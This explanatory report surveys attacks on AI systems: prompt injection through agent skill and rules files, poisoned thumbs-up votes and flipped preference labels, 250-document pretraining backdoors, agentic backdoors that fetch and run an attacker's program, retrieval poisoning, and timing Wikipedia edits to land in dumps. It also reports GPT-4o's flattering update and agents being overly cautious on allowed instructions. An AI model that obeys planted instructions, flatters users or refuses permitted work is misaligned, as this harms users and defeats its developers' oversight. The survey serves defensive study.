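Without a policy, agents followed between 41% and 79% of the context-dependent instructions. Three OpenAI and Anthropic models carried out an average of 46.8% of the instructions with no policy. When a policy forbade the action, they still carried out 26.1%. When a policy allowed it, they were overly cautious and carried out only 43.1%, even though obeying was correct.

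When the attacker could also add one sentence to the skill's description, which the agent reads before starting the task, the attack success rate under a policy forbidding the harmful step rose from 26.1% to 43.7%. Across the wider test, hiding the harmful step in a script worked better than writing it out, because agents often ran the script without reading it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed 8.5% of the plainly harmful instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 15.9%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini obeyed 68.3%. So models can learn to refuse the worst requests, and some had largely done so by early 2026, but lines like the backup instruction remained harder for them to refuse.

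Schmotz and colleagues recommend that agents treat skill files as untrusted by default, give each skill only the permissions it needs, and require authorization for actions that affect anything outside the machine. Under this approach, nothing in a rules file about code style could authorize an upload, however sensible it sounded.

### Resistance in late 2026

The models in both studies are now old, and their successors resist planted instructions much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI updated in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time when the instruction was in material the agent received through a tool, such as a web page or a code repository. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation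 for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those attackers could adapt their approach and had 200 attempts at each scenario.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document. It also reports that, in tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. The second result may matter more for rules files, because an agent that treats a tampered rule as a legitimate instruction will judge it much as it would judge a user's request.

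For the same reason, the low percentages cannot simply replace those from *Skill-Inject*. Most prompt-injection tests plant commands in places where an agent should not take orders, but an agent is supposed to follow its rules file. Results can also vary widely by setting, even for one model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, attackers got through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

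Even a low success rate matters, because an agent may load the same rules file every day for months. If each session had an independent 3.77% risk, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 19 sessions. Real sessions are not independent, since a model that recognizes a bad instruction once will probably recognize it again. But a popular template reaches many developers, who use different models and give them different tasks, and the attacker needs only some of those agents to follow the bad instruction.

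## How much can false feedback change a trained model?

In experiments on small open models, a hundred false ratings were enough to change which of two answers a model preferred on one topic. Attempts to make a model state an invented fact unprompted took thousands of false ratings and usually failed. The damage depends on what the attacker wants to change, how much honest feedback covers the same point, and how the developer uses ratings in training.

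### From a rating to a changed model

Each record in the preference data contains the user's prompt and either one answer rated thumbs up or down, or a pair of compared answers, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the standard way to train on such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already hold a conversation. They use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

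The reward model is trained on the assumption that a person prefers an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because the reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, a false rating can affect the scores of answers the attacker never saw.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one pair is:

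loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, w is the chosen answer ("winner") and l is the rejected one ("loser").
- π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer w to prompt x, and π(l|x) is the same for l.
- π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model must stay to the reference.
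- σ is the function defined above, and log is the natural logarithm.

Training reduces the average loss over all pairs. The loss for a pair falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference model. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it uses single answers. It makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

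### What one flipped label does

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and sees two answers, Canberra and Sydney. An honest rater chooses Canberra. Let m be the expression inside σ's parentheses, which is positive if the model has shifted toward answering Canberra since training began.

When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With the correct label, training pushes m upward with a strength of 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5. If a vandal swaps the labels, the loss is still 0.69, but training now pushes the model toward Sydney with the same strength.

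Now suppose that other training has raised m to 2. The honest label has a loss of 0.13 and a push of only 0.12, because the model already favors the correct answer. The false label has a loss of 2.13 and pushes toward Sydney with a strength of 0.88. A false label therefore pushes harder as the model gets better at the question.

Honest raters can still outvote the vandal if many of them rate this same pair. The pushes from honest and false labels cancel out when σ(m) equals the share of honest labels. With 10,000 honest labels and 100 false ones, σ(m) settles at about 99% in favor of Canberra. But if the 10,000 honest labels are about cooking and grammar, they do little to preserve the model's preference for Canberra.

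### An attack with only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 study from MIT by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, describes how ordinary users can teach a model false statements even though they can't write its answers. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when the false one appears.

The prompt has to resemble the question whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt. It should also produce the false answer often but not every time, because rewarding an answer the model always gives teaches it little. With such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time in the researchers' tests. Two open models with about 7 billion weights each, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

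The researchers then simulated the votes, mixed them with clean ratings from a public dataset, and trained Zephyr on the result, mostly with KTO. Their targets were invented animals, such as the "wag"; false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500; and code that skips the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection.

| Target and method | False ratings | Type of question | False or insecure answers |
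|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 51% to 65%, up from 5% |
| Financial news, KTO | 100 added to 10,000 clean | Two choices | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented facts, KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Invented animals, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 11% |
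| Invented animals, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

The financial result is the most worrying for a company that trains on votes, because only about 1% of the ratings were false. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of false ratings and much less on their share, as other researchers have reported for poisoned documents. They suggest this is because the false ratings all favor the same change, while the clean ones mostly concern other things and don't counteract it.

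One patient vandal could carry out this attack by casting 100 votes from a single account. Filtering out users whose votes look abnormal would make the attack harder. Ordinary capability tests would probably miss the change, since the model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved.

### Where the attack fell short

In a two-choice question the model only has to choose the false answer, while in an open-ended question it has to produce the false claim itself. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, 10% to 40% of them false, and the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them false, 16% of answers contained false claims, but few attackers could supply half of a large company's feedback.

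Insecure code was easier to spread than the invented animal, probably because the model could already write it. The votes only had to make such code more common, whereas they had to override the model's training to make it treat the animal as real. The coding result is more relevant to everyday use than the two-choice results, because people normally ask for code without offering the model two versions.

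Differences in training may partly explain the gap between the two kinds of question. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from breaking down.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The paper describes its effects as comparable to those under KTO, but the 11% under DPO is much closer to the 5% measured before the attack than to the 51% to 65% under KTO in the same kind of test. The DPO result shows at most that the weakness is not unique to KTO.

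The study covered two invented animals, four false financial stories and one coding flaw. It used open models and did not test any company's real feedback system. A company may filter ratings, limit how many it takes from each user, or combine them with other training signals. A test with 10,000 clean ratings also doesn't show what 100 false ones would do among millions.

### Earlier experiments

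In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested the effect of false labels from people hired to compare answers. They had a simulated annotator add a secret word to harmful requests and mark the more harmful answer as better, so that the model would behave safely until someone used the word. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognizing harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. The attacker had to poison about 5% for the behavior to appear in the finished chat model.

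The difference arises because the attacker labels answers only during reward model training. In the next stage, the language model writes new answers, and the attacker can affect their scores only through the reward model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, showed that an attack's effect depends on which labels are flipped as well as how many. Their method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels to make a model write longer, and so more expensive, answers. It picked pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer but not much worse. The resulting model wrote a longer answer than a cleanly trained one for 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the team flipped the same number of labels at random from pairs with a longer rejected answer. RankPoison also damaged the model's safety less than random flipping did, so the attack was harder to notice.

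*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarizes the main result of PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark that compared many models, as a log-linear relation between the amount of poison and its effect. This means that going from 0.1% to 1% poison adds about as much effect as going from 1% to 10%, so the first false labels do the most harm per label.

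### How many flips an attacker needs

A label-flipping attacker changes existing ratings, whereas an ordinary user can only add new ones. The attack therefore suits a patient insider who works as an annotator, or someone who has taken over an account with access to the dataset.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied this attack on DPO using a simplified "log-linear" model, which computes an answer's probability from a fixed list of features with one adjustable weight per feature. In the Canberra example, the honest and false pushes always add up to 1, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.12 and 0.88. For this reason, they prove, flipping a label in a log-linear model changes the training signal by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, however far training has gone. An attacker can calculate the effect of each possible flip in advance and look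 for a set that adds up to the desired change.

This also gives a minimum number of flips:

number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

Here G is how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is the number from the DPO loss. Each flip can cancel at most 2β of that pull. The number of flips the formula gives may not be enough for an attack to succeed. The researchers also give conditions under which they can prove that no attack with a given number of flips will work.

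The researchers tested the search on real Reddit comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test with 50 comparisons, their faster algorithm found all seven flips of a planned attack in about a seventh of a millisecond. But they had created the target by choosing those flips first, so they knew a solution existed. The test shows that an attacker can quickly find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that one exists for every goal.

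Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, take an attack that already works and reduce the number of labels it has to flip. A reward model often uses far fewer features to describe answers than the dataset has pairs, so many different sets of labels lead to the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the set that needs the fewest flips. The theory assumes that the attacker sees the whole dataset and can adjust the probability of each label, which is more freedom than a real annotator has.

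Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reach a less alarming result for attacks that add new pairs. They calculate how many false pairs would make a model behave almost exactly as the attacker wants across all prompts. In their formulas, the number certain to be enough grows in proportion to the clean dataset, so an attacker facing ten times as much honest data may need about ten times as many false pairs.

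This does not prove that an attacker needs many pairs, in proportion to the original data, although Yang and colleagues cite it as proof. The terms that grow with the clean data are in the upper bounds, so an attacker might succeed with fewer pairs. Nika and colleagues do give a minimum for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so it is uninformative once that dataset is large. It is most informative when the attacker's target is far from the reference model, where they also find that DPO resists attack better than RLHF.

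### Why both findings can hold

A hundred false ratings can change one answer, even if the number needed to control a whole model grows with the dataset. Hillel and colleagues tried to make a model prefer a few false statements, while the attacker in Nika and colleagues' theory has to bring the model's behavior close to a chosen target everywhere, despite any honest data that points another way.

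The minimum G/(2β) helps explain the difference. If every new honest pair contradicts the attacker's target, each one adds to G, and the attacker needs more flips as the dataset grows. But if the attacker wants the model to differ from an honestly trained one in only one answer, pairs about other topics add little to G. For example, 10,000 ratings of ordinary chat do little to counter a false headline about the S&P 500.

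The formula comes from a much simpler kind of model than Zephyr, so it can't predict the 73%. It also leaves out what a model learned before anyone rated its answers. That knowledge may be why invented animals rarely appeared in open-ended answers even though the clean ratings didn't cover them.

A large volume of feedback gives a company training a model only limited protection against false votes. Popular questions attract honest votes that can correct false ones, but questions about a minor company, an obscure medical treatment or a rarely used programming library may attract none. More feedback on popular subjects does not help with these.

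### Leaving out the riskiest ratings

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same mathematics for defense. Its method, Trim-K, calculates how much flipping each pair's label would matter and removes the K pairs where it would matter most. It does not try to identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

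The team trained simplified models on 160,000 comparisons after flipping 30% of the labels, far more than they expect in practice. They measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the most sensitive pairs, the difference was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.064 for the softer version.

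Trim-K helped much less against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular target. A standard technique that keeps the model close to its starting point gave 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.118. This attacker's flips were not concentrated on the pairs that Trim-K removes.

The developer also has to guess K, the largest number of flips to expect. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards honest data. In tests with fewer flips, the defense sometimes did more harm than the attack. The guarantees apply only to log-linear models, though the researchers have begun testing small models of other kinds.

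The effect of false feedback can also depend on its subject matter. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched small reward models for internal features linked to safety, such as refusing a harmful request. They used 32 of these features to rank about 102,000 training pairs by how strongly each one taught safe behavior. When they reversed the preference labels on a small number of the top-ranked pairs, the reward model's safety score fell sharply while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed. Removing some of the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety. A developer could use the same ranking to decide which labels a second person should check.

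### When honest votes push the wrong way

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

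OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

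OpenAI did not attribute the change to an attack. The people who approved of flattering answers may have been giving their honest opinion, and a filter that removed every fake account would have kept their votes.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs up and down, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. These users liked the update, as expected of a model trained to win approval. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users rate the model well.

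A change in behavior after training on feedback is therefore weak evidence of an attack, so investigators need to examine the votes themselves. Many similar prompts from a few accounts, all rewarding the same unlikely claim, would point to manipulation. But a careful attacker could make the votes resemble ordinary feedback, such as a mild preference for agreement across thousands of unrelated users, by rewarding something that many honest users also like.

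## How much poisoned public text does it take to affect training?

As few as 250 poisoned documents can make a model produce gibberish after a trigger word, even when it is also trained on hundreds of billions of other words. Getting a model to repeat a false claim or run a harmful command has usually taken thousands of documents or more. Either way, the attacker has to get the text into the training data.

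### From a web page to a model

Public text reaches a model through scheduled copies, web crawls and live retrieval. Wikimedia publishes complete copies of Wikipedia, called dumps, which developers download instead of crawling the site. Crawlers such as Common Crawl's collect pages from the rest of the web, and developers extract and filter the text before adding it to the training set. In live retrieval, a chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question, puts the pages it finds into the context window, and answers from them.

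Later corrections to a page do not reach a dump or crawl that already contains it, but live retrieval uses the current page.

### An edit timed for the copy

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how an attacker could exploit the dump schedule. English Wikipedia's dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each processing its share of the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when the last dump had reached an article and predict when the next one would, to within about an hour on average.

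Suppose editors remove every bad edit after exactly four minutes, and the page is copied once every 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. An edit made at a random moment has a 4 in 43,200 chance of being copied, or about 0.009%. An edit made in the four minutes before the copy is always included, even though editors remove it minutes later. An attacker who knew only the hour of the copy would still succeed 4 times in 60, which is 720 times as often as someone editing at random.

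About 32% of the reversions in the study took more than an hour. Using these times and allowing for uncertainty in the predictions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tried every article once could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many of the smaller Wikipedias were easier targets because their dumps finish sooner and run at a steadier pace.

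Rate limits and bans would stop anyone from editing every article, so the 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in a dump. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 such edits to place 250 in a dump. The researchers inferred how long bad edits last from records of past reversions and made no edits themselves.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two defenses. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order, so that attackers would not know when to make their edits. It could also hold each copy for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Extending this window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Either defense would stop most lone vandals. But a group of fake accounts could keep restoring an edit until it was copied, and a patient insider or account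 hijacker with moderator rights could approve it during the hold.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the dumps. It does report progress against a related attack on image datasets, many of which are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired domain names on such a list and serve different images from them. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images. Six datasets have since added hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject any changed file. Hashes also reject files with harmless changes, and only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset matched the originals exactly.

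Wikipedia also makes up less of the training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that it supplied 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. The first figure is a share of words and the second a share of documents, but the drop is far too large to be explained by that difference.

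### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

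The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, appeared, and then produce gibberish. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

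A likely reason is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so little of it competes with the poisoned text, as with false ratings on obscure subjects. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned text.

The experiment does not show that 250 documents can make a model state falsehoods, give dangerous advice or act against its user. Souly and colleagues checked for the gibberish right after the first phase of training and did not test whether it survives the later phases that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

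Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that the low count helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was already getting any text into a training set. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Comments as a way in

Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker could get text into a training set by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 0.13% of all pages.

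At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to place 250 comments. One who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, if the crawler visited them all. Both numbers are probably too low, because some sites block automated comments in ways that don't show up in a stored copy of the page. The team posted nothing on real sites.

To test whether such comments would change a model, they trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favored company rose by 19 percentage points. After ordinary assistant training on unpoisoned data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. Smaller models kept more of the increase.

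### Harmful commands and false beliefs

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behavior and followed it through every phase of training. They trained models from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data in the later phases that turned the models into agents that work at a computer's command line. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, but they described downloading and running a program from what was really the attacker's server as normal practice whenever a certain trigger appeared.

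One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command.

| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with a success |
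|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 600 million to 4 billion | Either | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |

The alarming 92.7% result required about 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish attack. On a single attempt, the agent produced the command about half the time. The results for smaller numbers of documents come from one training run each and follow no clear pattern, so they can't establish a threshold, but the attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents.

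Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable at the highest dose, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in later training. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger that never appeared in later training, while Graf and colleagues planted a preference between two companies, which can show up in any comparison of them. Neither team tested models near the size of today's leading ones.

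Instilling a false belief also seems to take more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) further trained models on documents that treated a false claim as true. It typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents before the models' answers reflected the claim, and more if the claim was implausible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. An attacker on the open web would find this harder, since the false documents would be a tiny part of the training data and would compete with true ones.

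### Whether the count or the share matters

Two studies of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, complicate the idea that poisoning takes a constant number of examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poisoned examples to pass on a sentiment about a chosen subject. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

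*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the minimum number of poisoned examples needed for an attack depended on how the developer trained the model. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, 500 poisoned examples taught a model to answer in German after a trigger, but 400 did not. Adding clean data weakened the effect of the 500 poisoned examples once the average batch contained less than one of them. An attack with 1,500 poisoned examples still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

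An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to think in percentages. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage and fitted it with a formula:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted constants. The researchers prove that if poison affected training smoothly, a would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. They attribute this to rare examples, which account for much of what a model learns but are hard to protect from poison.

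### Filtering and its limits

Developers can remove some poison before training. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left in about two-thirds of the false or biased claims, which look like ordinary text.

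Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be difficult for a similar reason. Their poison reads like ordinary documentation, and a filter that misses even a small fraction of it may let through enough for the attack to work. They think restricting what the agent can do is more practical, as Schmotz and colleagues recommend for skills. This would help against all four attackers because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

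### Poisoning what a chatbot looks up

Poisoning live retrieval takes far fewer documents than poisoning training data because a planted page competes only with the other pages that a search returns for the same question. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against such attacks, describes an earlier experiment called PoisonedRAG in which five planted passages per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each passage combined text that matched the question with text that led the model to a false answer.

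A single page can be enough. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested agents that solve computer security exercises and look up other people's published solutions. On five exercises that the agents had always solved, one false write-up cut their success to zero or nearly zero. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce and could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

The damage is also easier to undo. If the site deletes the page, agents stop finding it once the search tool updates its index. Someone may still have to clear copies from an agent's saved memory, but nobody has to retrain a model.

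### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of websites, now known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, which it called "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

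Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers about obscure claims that few other sites covered. They concluded that chatbots cite these sites for lack of better sources, known as a data void. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

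The choice of questions makes a large difference. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about topics with little mainstream coverage, and two newer models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found that language matters too. In 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election, assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

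These findings fit a deliberate campaign that works mostly through search. The two explanations are compatible, because an attacker can fill a data void on purpose. But a chatbot that cites a Pravda page has just looked it up, so the citation is weak evidence about whether the network's articles changed the model in training. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would be a better test of that. Some developers have acted before the question is settled, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's sites from a model's training data.

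Other Russian operators have planned to imitate Wikipedia. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including one with false material about Armenian politicians. The company built at least three such sites before their hosting provider blocked them.

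## How quickly does Wikipedia catch vandalism, and what does it miss?

Measurements from the late 2000s suggest that Wikipedia's volunteers and software removed about half of all vandalism within minutes. The rest included plausible false statements that stood for months or years. How long a bad edit stays up matters for AI because a program can pick it up only while it is on the page.

### Six layers of defense

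A list on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, sorts the defenses against vandalism by speed, from automated filters to editors who come across a bad edit while browsing. Administrators can also protect pages and block accounts.

| Layer | When it acts | What it depends on | Whom it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit filters | Before the edit goes live | Rules that volunteers have written | Lone vandals who repeat a known pattern |
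| Automatic reverting | Seconds after the edit | A score for the edit | Lone vandals who make obvious changes |
| Patrollers | Seconds to minutes after the edit | A feed of new edits, often ranked by risk | Vandals whom the software missed |
| Watchlists | When a watcher next looks | Changes to pages an editor has chosen to follow | Anyone whose edit looks wrong to someone who knows the page |
| Page protection | Before anyone can edit | The editor's rights | Anonymous vandals and new fake accounts |
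| Blocks | After an administrator finds abuse | The record of one account or address | A known vandal, until that person returns under another name |

An edit filter can refuse an edit, warn the editor, or let the edit through with a tag for others to check. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes in German, counts 155 people with the right to manage English Wikipedia's filters. It advises them to refuse edits rarely and only after thorough discussion. An editor whose edit is refused can report the refusal as a mistake.

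Patrollers often use programs such as Huggle to work through recent changes. Protecting pages and blocking users takes up administrators' time. *How many actions by administrators does it take to clean up spam?* (MER-C and Smallbones, 2020) estimates this burden from data on those actions. Some language editions also hold back certain edits until a trusted editor approves them.

Most of these layers do little against a patient insider or a hijacked trusted account. Both can edit many protected pages, and an insider who becomes an administrator can decide whom to block, as happened in the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia.

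### Minutes for most edits, months for a few

In 2007, researchers published an analysis of 58 million Wikipedia edits made up to October 2006. They looked for edits that someone later undid completely, with a comment or tool that suggested the person was repairing damage. They found about 2.1 million incidents and estimated that 42% were repaired within a single page view, but that 11% lasted for more than 100 views and 0.75% for more than 1,000.

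In the most-viewed case, someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message". It stayed blank for 35 hours and received about 120,000 views. A widely read page can have few editors, and people edited this one only about once every 19 days. The method also misses any damage that nobody repaired.

In a 2009 study for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, Cobb searched the histories of 100 random articles for the most recent clear vandalism in each and recorded how long it had lasted. The median was four minutes, but about 10% of the vandalism lasted for months or years. These long-lasting edits were often small changes, such as a misspelled name or a plausible but wrong location.

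The median correction time does not reflect how long a few edits last. Of the 23 corrected cases with published times, the 11 fastest took eight minutes in total, and the slowest took 106 days, or 89% of the combined time that all 23 edits stood. Two more cases had gone uncorrected until Cobb found them, but including them raises the median only to five minutes. A program that copies pages at random moments is far more likely to pick up one of the few lasting edits than any of the quickly corrected ones, unless an attacker times an edit to coincide with the copying.

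Cobb found that the times roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which the share of edits that survive longer than time t shrinks in proportion to:

1 / tᵃ

Cobb put the exponent *a* between 0.25 and 0.40. With those values, an edit that has lasted an hour has a 40% to 56% chance of lasting ten hours in total. When *a* is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so Cobb considered the average of any sample meaningless.

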